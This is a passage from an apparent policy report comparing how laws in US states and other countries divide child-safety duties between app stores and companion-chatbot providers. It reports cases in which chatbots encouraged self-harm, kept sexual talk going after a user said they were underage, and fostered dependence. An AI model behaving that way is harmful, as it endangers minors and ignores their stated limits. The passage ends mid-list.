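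It also affects how much evidence Texas needs, though perhaps less than one might expect. Pitman wrote that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because Texas had offered nothing to connect its methods to its goals. The Fifth Circuit thought age checks, consent and ratings would likely protect children's safety and privacy, and saw a "reasonable fit" between the methods and the aim of helping parents supervise downloads. It cited a brief from child-safety groups on the need to protect children, which mentions chatbots encouraging self-harm.

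That brief gives stronger evidence of the problem than of parental consent as a solution. It describes harm inside apps that stores present as suitable for young teenagers, but it does not establish how often parents would have refused a consent request. Many would presumably approve an app labeled 13+. The Fifth Circuit called the law's burden on companies minimal, which is easier to accept for Apple than for a small developer who must now track consent and significant changes state by state.

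### What *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* changed

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld another Texas age-check law, which requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults, unlike minors, have a right to see much of that material. The Court treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping minors out, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

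Before *Free Speech Coalition*, opponents of age checks could rely on *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law meant to keep minors from harmful material online. Now a state law that requires adults to prove their age does not automatically face strict scrutiny.

The two courts in the app store case applied the decision differently. The Fifth Circuit adopted its version of intermediate scrutiny and the principle that a state need not solve a whole problem at once. In the Western District of Texas, Judge Pitman cited the law the Supreme Court had upheld, which requires age checks specifically for sexual material, and called it a narrower alternative already in force. He reasoned that Texas therefore has less need to require age checks for every app.

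Pitman's reading seems closer to the facts of *Free Speech Coalition*, which concerned material that minors have no right to see. Most apps contain no such material, and a sixteen-year-old generally has a right to read a newspaper without permission. The Fifth Circuit can reply that its conclusion rests mainly on a separate line of commercial speech cases. If the courts reject that reasoning, *Free Speech Coalition* alone probably will not be enough to uphold a law that covers every app.

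Under the decision, states would be on safer legal ground than Texas if they required age checks only for chatbots that offer sexual role-play, because such a law would be much closer to the one the Supreme Court upheld. Legislators would still have to define which chatbots the law covered. The one-third threshold would work badly because the share of a chatbot's replies that are sexual changes with what its users ask for, whereas a website's owner can count its pages. A test based on features, like Apple's question about romantic companions, would be easier to apply.

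## Duties placed on the chatbot's provider

The age signal that California will require under AB 1043 is useful only if the provider has to act on it. Several states have passed laws that set out what a provider must do. Unlike app store rules, these laws apply to the conversation itself and cover a chatbot's website as well as its app.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service, some voice-controlled speakers, and video game characters that cannot discuss sex, self-harm or anything outside the game. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a general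 chatbot that remembers its users probably counts as a companion chatbot, even if its provider never marketed it as a friend.

The law calls the provider an "operator" and gives it three duties toward all users:

- Tell users that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person might take it for a human.
- Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
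- Disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

A provider without such a protocol may not let the chatbot talk to anyone.

If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This second requirement does not cover most sex scenes written in text, because they are not images and usually do not directly instruct the minor.

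From July 1, 2027, providers must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. As with Apple's enforcement totals, a rise in that number will be hard to interpret. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed a much more detailed law, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill. The bill built on the framework of a ballot initiative that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had backed earlier, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer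 Protection Committee.

Most of the law's duties start on July 1, 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a provider to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from doing 14 things with a child under 18. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and presenting purchases as necessary to the relationship. Rauh and colleagues found designs much like some of these in companion apps.

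Children's accounts must also start with protective settings that only a parent can change. These turn off push notifications and limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. They also turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the provider must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A substantial modification is any update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Switching to a warmer model on the provider's own server could qualify.

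Independent audits must begin by 2029, but providers with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialized companion apps. Penalties run up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue, or their parents can sue on their behalf.

The law may also leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a later date, and California laws normally take effect on the following January 1, six months before the new duties begin. During the gap, neither law would require break reminders or limits on sexual images for minors, though the suicide protocol would still cover everyone.

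### New York and other states

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025 and protects users of all ages. Providers must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). They must also tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours during it, that they are not communicating with a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that users cannot sue under the law.

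Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second, stricter law on October 28, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The banned features include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can ask a court for damages, the destruction of data or the shutdown of the chatbot. Providers had about nine weeks to prepare.

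Most state laws on companion chatbots are less strict. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, they require "reasonable measures" against risks such as romantic bonds, and they protect minors only if the provider "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor.

More laws may follow. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, warns of a patchwork of laws that complicates compliance without protecting children, and argues that many bills copy ineffective ideas from social media regulation, such as age verification and blanket bans. New York's second law is open to the criticism about age verification because it relies on age checks, but its ban covers only particular features, not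 all use by minors.

### The GUARD Act and other federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025. In its original form, it would bar providers from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify every user's age. It would also create criminal penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. California, by contrast, lets minors use companion chatbots under restrictions.

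The two houses of Congress disagree about how much to demand of online services. In June 2026 the House passed a child-safety package by 267 votes to 117. The package lacked a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), which senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, which address AI chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

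Senators have also introduced at least two more chatbot bills. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal requirements for providers on child safety, privacy and parental controls, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would ban chatbots from having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In late October, Levy said Congress was doing little to regulate AI, and the GUARD Act was apparently still a bill in December.

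### When the duties apply, and what an age signal adds

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who triggers the duty | Would a store's age signal supply the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, general duties | In force | Every user | Not needed |
| SB 243, duties toward minors | In force, apparently until January 1, 2027 | A user the provider knows is a minor | Probably, if the provider requests one |
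| Adam's Law | Signed; most duties start July 1, 2027 | Children, or every user if the provider does not determine ages | Yes |
| New York's first law | In force | Every user | Not needed |
| New York's second law | Signed; starts January 1, 2027 | Minors, whom the provider must identify | Unclear |
| Most other state companion laws | Varies | A user the provider knows or has reason to believe is a minor | Probably |
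| GUARD Act, as introduced | Bill | Every user for age checks; minors for the ban | Not if it rests on an unchecked birth date |

Under AB 1043, a provider that receives an age signal is treated as having actual knowledge of the user's age range "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. That knowledge also applies when the user reaches the service another way. If a girl's phone identifies her as fifteen, the provider cannot treat her as an adult when she signs in to its website.

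AB 1043 starts on the same day that SB 243's duties toward known minors apparently end, so its age signal will matter mainly under Adam's Law. That law lets providers either determine users' ages, starting with the signal, or apply the child protections to everyone. A general homework helper might choose the second option, but a romantic companion app could not, because it would have to stop simulating romantic interest in adult users too. A provider that bars children must still follow the age rule and publish a description of how it does so.

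LaCasse reports that New York's second law requires providers to use multiple age assurance methods, at least one of which must not rely on government identification. An app store's age signal might count as one method, but it is unlikely to be enough alone.

When the age signal conflicts with a developer's own information about a user, AB 1043 requires the developer to rely on its own information if that information is clear and convincing. It is unclear whether a user typing "I'm fifteen" meets that standard, particularly in an app where people pretend to be someone else. The provider can at least program its system to detect the statement and ask about it, while the app store never receives the statement.

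### Lawsuits over young users' deaths

Families began suing chatbot companies before any of these laws existed. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots.

An important question in the case was whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective design even if nobody proves it was careless, but courts have traditionally applied that law to goods rather than ideas. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies as speech.

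In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Under this approach, a family can fairly easily challenge a missing age check, but a claim that a particular reply was harmful is harder to separate from the ideas in that reply.

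The ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested Conway's reasoning in that case.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, yet ChatGPT continued the conversations. If so, OpenAI already had information about the risk. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. A provider can therefore try to defend itself against a child's family by citing a minimum-age rule that it did not enforce.

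Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

State governments have brought their own cases. Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. Those laws generally prohibit unfair or deceptive business conduct, so the states may be able to win without proving that a chatbot is a product.

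### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists the FTC's scrutiny among the influences on state and federal bills.

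The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders did not require any company to change its chatbot, although the answers could support later enforcement. Alphabet owns Google Play, but the inquiry concerned companies' chatbots, not the stores that distribute them.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than any other major provider, barring users under 18 from open-ended chat by November 25, 2025. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit before the deadline. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with its characters.

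A store could not have made the same change. It could have raised the app's age rating or removed it, but either step would have affected the app's other features and left the website untouched.

### Teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied how young people describe these chatbots on Reddit. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and searched them for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse. An AI model then selected posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds and extracted quotations from them. The researchers grouped 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts into topics and interpreted them.

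Some users described chatbots that ignored their limits. One had set up a character as a parent figure, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Another said a chatbot started flirting during role-play and continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. In that account, the chatbot already had the information that age signals are meant to provide, and this did not stop it.

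Other users described what they had lost because of restrictions. One had relied on a companion app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Another stopped using a service that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers could expose or identify them. Some wanted limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative role-play too. Their objection also supports rules on particular features over a complete ban.

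The same study shows why a provider might still restrict more than sexual content. Some users gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with friends, and one reported a panic attack when the service went down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the user knew was not real. Such dependence gives the provider a reason to act, but it could also make a sudden ban painful for these users.

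These accounts cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for signs of attachment and distress. Nobody verified the users' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts that the model labeled as teenagers' were in fact theirs, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

### A conversation about suicide

Suppose that the fifteen-year-old in Los Angeles from the earlier example is using the invented chatbot late one night in autumn 2027, with her account linked to her mother's. For two weeks she has told it that she feels like a burden. Tonight she writes that she is going to kill herself. Under Adam's Law, a careful provider could respond like this:

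1. Its software flags the message before the model's reply appears.
2. The app shows her a crisis referral instead, with a button that connects her directly to 988, the national crisis line.
3. The provider judges the threat credible and imminent. It notifies her mother and tells the girl that it is doing so, unless the notice would put her at risk of serious harm.
4. It preserves the relevant conversations for at least three years.

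Lecher writes that providers will have to alert parents. Under the text, however, when a threat is detected, the provider can instead offer a direct connection to a crisis line, which matters for a child who is in danger at home.

Apple could do none of this because it cannot read her message. A time limit set on the phone could close the app at midnight, but that would also cut off her access to the crisis referral. If someone reported the conversation the next day, Apple could investigate and remove the app, but too late to help her.

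The provider still has to decide how much evidence justifies an alert. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed excerpts from real Character.AI conversations to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide as high risk, while experts looked for patterns such as repeated references to self-harm. The experts preferred to involve other people only in a crisis, but parents wanted to know about more than crises.

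Adam's Law is closer to the experts' view, since it requires an alert or a direct connection only for a credible and imminent threat. To recognize a pattern like the girl's, the provider needs the earlier conversations as well as the latest message. The law requires a chatbot's memory to be off by default for children, but it lets the provider keep using information necessary for the child's safety.

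## How other countries divide the duty between stores and providers

American states have mostly written separate laws for app stores and for chatbot providers. Australia regulates both through one set of codes, and Brazil's child protection statute also covers both. Singapore has a code for app stores alone. The United Kingdom and the European Union mainly regulate services that carry other people's content, and many chatbots do not carry such content.

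### Australia's code for app stores

Australia's nine Age-Restricted Material Codes are meant to keep children away from pornography, high-impact violence, and material on self-harm or disordered eating. They took effect on March 9, 2026, according to CADE Project's *Australia expands age verification rules to AI chatbots*. Industry associations drafted them, but the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, decides whether to register them and then enforces them. In April 2025 the commissioner took the preliminary view that the drafts would not give the community appropriate safeguards, and the associations had to revise them, eSafety says.

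The code for stores, eSafety's *Schedule 7* (2025), requires them to take appropriate steps to stop children from downloading apps rated 18+. Since September 9, 2026, those steps must include age assurance. A store can take some other appropriate action instead if age assurance is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable, or if a written risk assessment finds that children are unlikely to download adult apps from the store.

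Stores must also:

- review apps before release, as far as is reasonably practicable
- consider whether a developer's age rating is appropriate, and act if the developer won't fix a doubtful one, which can mean delisting the app
- accept complaints about developers who fail to resolve a user's report
- require apps devoted to pornography or self-harm material, by contract, to check ages where another code demands it

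The code limits what reviewers are expected to do. It distinguishes a chess game, whose content a store can see in the submitted software, from apps that mainly deliver content from elsewhere. Chatbots fall into the second group. The code's guidance lets stores take into account, in their review procedures, that they may see little or nothing of what such apps display after installation.

The duty to check ages depends on the app's rating, which comes from a private company's questionnaire. Apple's new descriptor makes the invented chatbot with a mildly romantic persona 18+, so Apple must check the age of a fifteen-year-old in Sydney who tries to download it. If the same app has a lower rating on Google Play, Google has no such duty. The code also doesn't clearly require Google to question that rating, because its requirement to reconsider ratings covers pornography, self-harm and simulated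 gambling, but not romance.

The code also excludes a store's own apps. For example, it does not require Google Play to restrict downloads of Gemini, although Google may have duties under other codes as Gemini's provider.

### Australia's rules for chatbot providers

According to Australia's eSafety regulator, a companion chatbot's provider must either prevent the chatbot from generating sexually explicit and other age-restricted material or use appropriate age assurance. The provider must also supply crisis and mental health information. California's Adam's Law offers a similar choice between checking ages and protecting everyone, but it forbids a much longer list of behavior. In Australia, the invented chatbot's persona might not trigger the provider's duty, because it describes nothing explicit.

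The codes also cover some related services. A social network that adds a companion chatbot generally has to assess the risk of that feature under eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026). A separate equipment code, eSafety's *Schedule 8* (2025), covers companies that supply operating systems.

None of the codes requires a particular method of age assurance or a government ID, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). A company that breaches a direction to comply faces a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety says it looks for systemic failures, so one child getting past a check would not normally lead to a case.

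eSafety named chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material among its first enforcement priorities for 2026. Another was to make sure that app stores and search engines enforce their own terms of service. Just before the codes took effect, it indicated that it was prepared to use its powers against such "gatekeeper" services when AI services failed to verify ages, as LatestLY's *Australia AI Crackdown* reported. That would let it put pressure on a foreign chatbot provider that ignored its letters.

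Some providers changed their products before the codes began. In October 2025, eSafety sent four companion providers, including Chai and Character.AI, legally enforceable notices asking how they protected children, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*. Chai then restricted free access to companion chats, began redirecting prompts linked to certain harms and improved its reporting tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research*. The notices probably contributed, but the companies also knew the codes were coming, and Character.AI was facing lawsuits in the United States.

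### Talkie's removal

In late November 2026 Apple removed the companion chatbot Talkie from its App Store worldwide, citing sexual content. Talkie, owned by the Chinese company MiniMax, lets users create characters and talk to them. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism had collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States who found sexual or abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. Apple removed the app after the reporters asked it for comment, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

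Talkie had 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). Company documents reportedly showed that people spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart. On November 24, Talkie was still on Google Play, where it had more than 50 million downloads.

Both stores already labeled Talkie 18+, yet thousands of children had reportedly used it. The label was right, so a better questionnaire would not have helped. But the case does not prove that Australia's download checks fail. Some of the children were in the United States, and others may have avoided a download check by installing the app before the checks began, borrowing an adult's account or using the website.

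Talkie itself closed part of that gap days after Apple's decision by blocking web users in Australia and the UK, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). As with the "nudify" apps, the store acted after outsiders produced evidence. Press accounts of Talkie's removal mention no order from a regulator.

### The Digital Duty of Care Act

On November 25, 2026, Australia's Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. It requires online services, including apps and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it occurs, and raises the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). Companies must also assess their risks in writing every year (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*,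 2026).

The Australian government's proposed digital duty of care would cover both app stores and generative AI services, according to the Department of Infrastructure's policy paper *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (May 2026). Under such a duty, a store would be responsible for the risks of its own service, and a provider for the risks of its chatbot's conversations.

The lower house also voted to classify chatbots as harmful if they simulate emotional intimacy and encourage users to depend on them in place of human relationships. Services would have to protect children from such chatbots, though children could still use AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Neither store's rules cover this harm, and regulators will find it harder to prove than explicit material.

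The Act gives the commissioner a more direct power over stores, and that power is already in effect. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the commissioner can issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites predominantly used or designed to generate fake nude images. The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gave a store 24 hours to comply unless the commissioner allowed longer, and let the store ask a tribunal to review the decision. By comparison, San Francisco's city attorney gave Apple and Google 28 days and had no court order to back the demand.

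The word "predominantly" limits which apps a notice can remove. A notice could remove a dedicated "nudify" app, but it probably could not have removed Grok in January 2026, since most people used Grok for other things. A face-swap app would be a difficult case, because the commissioner would need evidence of what its users mostly do with it.

The law may also let Australians sue for harm. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes a law lecturer who describes this as a right to sue social media companies. It is less clear whether parents could use this right against a companion app.

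Critics object mainly to the law's breadth. The US ambassador argued that vaguely defined harms and very large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and the opposition leader has promised to repeal the law if his party wins in 2028. Breadth is a stronger objection to a general duty of care than to the codes, which name the material they cover.

The explicit rule that stores must check ages before 18+ downloads may soon end. The September draft would have repealed the industry codes when the general duty started, a year after the bill became law. If the Act kept that provision, the rule will end in late 2027, and stores will then have to work out from the general duty, and any rules made under it, whether to keep checking.

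### Brazil and Singapore

Brazil's Law 15.211 of 2025, known as the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, took effect in March 2026. It requires app stores and operating systems to assess users' ages, offer parents supervision tools and pass an age signal to apps. Minors also need a parent's consent to download an app, and a store may not treat silence as consent. In these respects the law combines the Texas and California models.

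Under the statute, providers cannot leave the work to the store. A provider whose service is unsuitable for minors must verify ages itself and may not rely on a declaration of age. Services that minors are likely to use must also have default settings that avoid compulsive use, which could matter for companion apps that reward daily visits. Apple's A18 label for romantic companions helps the store decide which downloads to block, but it does not determine whether the provider has met these duties.

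Brazil's written rules are therefore stricter than Australia's for the fifteen-year-old with the invented chatbot. Her parent must approve the download even when the app is rated A14, and the provider must consider the app's design whatever its rating.

Singapore's Code of Practice for Online Safety for App Distribution Services names the app stores of Apple, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Samsung. They had until the end of March 2026 to introduce age assurance and keep minors from downloading adult apps. The code sets no rules for providers on what their chatbots output. A companion app that avoids an adult rating therefore faces little scrutiny under the code beyond the store's ordinary review.

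### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines, pornography services and "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter what others post. Parliament wrote it mainly with social media in mind. In November 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter that a site where people share chatbots they made is a user-to-user service, and that a chatbot that searches the web can count as a search service. Providers of AI-generated pornography must check users' ages.

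A private conversation with a chatbot that does none of these things can fall outside the Act. If a teenager in London talks to a romantic character that another user published, the service has duties to protect her, but it may have none under this law if the provider wrote the same character itself. The Act probably covers Talkie because it hosts user-made characters.

In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the Act's illegal content duties to all AI chatbots. Those duties would help against child abuse material and encouragement of suicide, but would not by themselves stop a chatbot from flirting with a fifteen-year-old or making her dependent on it, because neither is necessarily illegal.

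App stores have no safety duties under the Act so far. Ofcom must report by January 2027 on children's use of app stores and whether the stores should do more. Ministers can then extend the Act to cover app stores.

### The European Union

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The App Store and Google Play are platforms under this law, and because of their size they must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to children. The Act does not impose a general duty to check ages, and it states that Article 28 does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor. However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend age verification for pornography and other high-risk services.

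Chatbots fit this law poorly because an online platform stores information that users provide and spreads it to the public, while a companion chatbot's reply goes to one person. An app with a public gallery of user-made characters fits the definition better, but Article 28 exempts small companies, which probably include many makers of companion apps.

In October 2025 the Commission requested information from Apple and Google on how they apply age ratings and keep users, including minors, from downloading harmful apps such as "nudify" tools. Such a request is an early step and is not an accusation of a violation.

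The EU has also developed an age verification app that could serve stores and chatbot providers alike. It works roughly as follows:

1. An adult proves their age once, for example with a national electronic ID.
2. The app stores a credential confirming that its holder is over 18.
3. When a service asks, the app presents proof of that fact without the holder's name or birth date.

The design can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without disclosing the document that supports it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services says the European Commission and Google Wallet have both deployed age checks of this type. The method addresses much of the privacy objection to age checks. It is less useful to a provider that wants different settings at 13 and 16, because a user's failure to prove they are over 18 does not show whether they have reached either age.

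### Who checks, who changes the product and who pays

| Law or code | Who must check age | Who must change the product | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, codes | Stores, for 18+ apps; chatbot providers that do not block restricted material | Chatbot providers that do not check ages | A$49.5 million, for breaching a direction |
| Australia, 2026 Act | Depends on the service | Any covered service, to reduce foreseeable harm | 5% of global revenue |
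| Brazil | Stores and operating systems; providers of services unsuitable for minors | Providers of services minors are likely to use | 10% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation |
| Singapore, store code | Five named stores | Nobody beyond the stores | S$1 million |
| UK | Services with pornography or other content most harmful to children | User-to-user and search services | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
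| EU | No general duty | Platforms open to minors, except small companies | 6% of worldwide turnover |

In each system, the regulator fines the company that failed in its own duty. It does not fine a store merely for listing a chatbot that gave a bad reply, or a provider because a store misjudged someone's age.

The size of the fine seems to explain little about the stores' behavior. Singapore's fine is trivial for Apple, yet Apple began blocking 18+ downloads in February, about five weeks before Singapore's deadline and more than six months before Australia's. A narrow instruction with a deadline may be easier to obey than a broad duty with a much larger penalty. Being able to build one system for Singapore, Australia and Brazil probably also helped Apple.

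### Results so far

The download blocks in Australia, Brazil and Singapore are the clearest result of foreign store duties. Nobody has published how many minors the blocks have stopped or how many adults they have stopped by mistake. Australia's code lets eSafety require a compliance report from each store, but no report is due before March 2027.

Provider duties have produced smaller and more varied changes, such as Chai's new limits. In the UK, Ofcom fined the company behind a "nudify" website £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check ages. No app store could have imposed that penalty on a website provider.

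Other parts of these systems have yet to be tested. Australia's general duty of care would not start until late 2027 under the draft's timetable, and the UK has not decided whether stores should have duties. Brazil's provider duties have been in force for less than a year, and most of the visible changes there have come from Apple and Google. In the EU, the Digital Services Act may not require providers of one-to-one companion chatbots to protect minors, so its fines for failing to do so may not apply to them.

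## Where store control does not reach

The fifteen-year-old in Sydney whose iPhone refuses to download an 18+ chatbot can try the chatbot's website in the phone's browser instead. Apple's rating, review and download block concern the app, and none of them applies to the site. The web is one of six main routes around a store's full check, and somebody keeps a degree of control on each:

| Route | What the store checks | Who can still restrict it |
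|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Nothing | The provider; parents, through web filters |
| Desktop program from the provider's site | Nothing | The provider; the operating system's maker, mainly against malware |
| Chatbot inside a messaging or game app | The host app | The host company; the provider; the store, by acting against the host |
| Model on the user's own computer | Nothing | Whoever controls the computer |
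| Assistant built into the phone | Nothing | The phone or system maker; parents, through settings |
| Alternative distribution | Apple reviews the app less fully; Google is starting to check who made it | The other marketplace; the provider; Apple and Google in part |

### Browsers and desktop programs

The web is probably the largest of these routes. Judging from Sensor Tower's figures for early 2026, people spent about 56% of their generative AI time on websites, even though nearly two-thirds of them used only mobile apps.

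In its guidelines, Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet", and offers its Safari browser as an alternative. A website needs no approval from Apple and carries no age rating, and its developer pays Apple no commission on subscriptions. Users can save the site to the home screen, where it looks much like an app.

Parents can still turn on the phone's web filters, or block a site if they know its name. The provider has as much control on its website as in its app, because the account, the hidden instructions and the model are usually the same. After Apple removed Talkie, only Talkie itself could block web users in Australia and the UK, which it did. But Apple and Google send their age signals to apps, so a provider that relies on those signals will not know the age of someone who has only used its website.

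Developers can also distribute desktop programs outside the app store. When a developer offers a Mac program on its own site, Apple checks the program's security but does not rate or review what a chatbot in it writes. Apple's current concern with desktop software is access to data. A program with Full Disk Access, a permission meant for backup tools, can read a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. Apple plans to make that permission harder to grant because the risks will grow as AI agents become more capable. The change would protect private messages from agents that might mishandle them, but it would not protect a child from what a companion chatbot writes on a laptop.

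### Chatbots inside other apps, and models without a provider

Some people use a chatbot without installing a separate app for it. For example, Meta put an assistant inside WhatsApp, and Snapchat has one called My AI. The store rates and reviews the host app, and the chatbot may be a small part of it.

Apple's rule 4.7 holds the developer of a host app responsible for the chatbots inside it and requires an index that links to all of them. A reviewer could use the index to pick a few chatbots for testing, but could not test thousands. The host company can cut off a single bad chatbot without affecting the rest of its service, whereas Apple would have to threaten action against the whole messaging app. That threat is less believable when hundreds of millions of people use the app to talk to their families.

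Parents may also not notice a child's use of a chatbot inside another app. Apple's new Time Allowances let parents limit a child's hours in categories of apps such as games and social media. An hour with a companion character inside a game would presumably count as an hour of gaming.

Running a model on one's own computer bypasses both the app store and the provider. Several AI companies publish models that anyone can download and use without an account. No company sees the conversation, so none can show a crisis referral or notice that the user is fifteen. The only remaining safeguards are the model's training, which a skilled user can partly undo, and any limits a parent has set on the computer. Running a good model takes some knowledge and a fairly powerful machine, so probably few young teenagers do it, but duties placed on stores and providers largely do not reach those who do.

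### Apple's notarization

Apple stays much more involved when an iPhone app comes from another store. In the European Union, developers can distribute apps through other marketplaces or from their own websites. Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act led to other marketplaces there in December 2025 (Apple, 2025). Brazil followed in June 2026. Apple had settled with the country's competition regulator, CADE, in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *Apple opens iOS to rival app stores in Brazil after antitrust settlement*.

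Apple's fees give chatbot providers a reason to leave the App Store. In Brazil, Apple's standard charge on a new subscription is 21%, plus 5% if Apple processes the payment, which comes to $2.60 on a $10 subscription. Small developers pay $1.50. Outside the App Store, Apple takes 50 cents, but the developer has to pay someone else to process the payment.

Every one of these apps must still pass notarization, a lighter review that combines automated checks with human ones. Apple's *Changes to iOS in Brazil* sets out how it works:

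1. The developer submits the app to Apple and selects alternative distribution.
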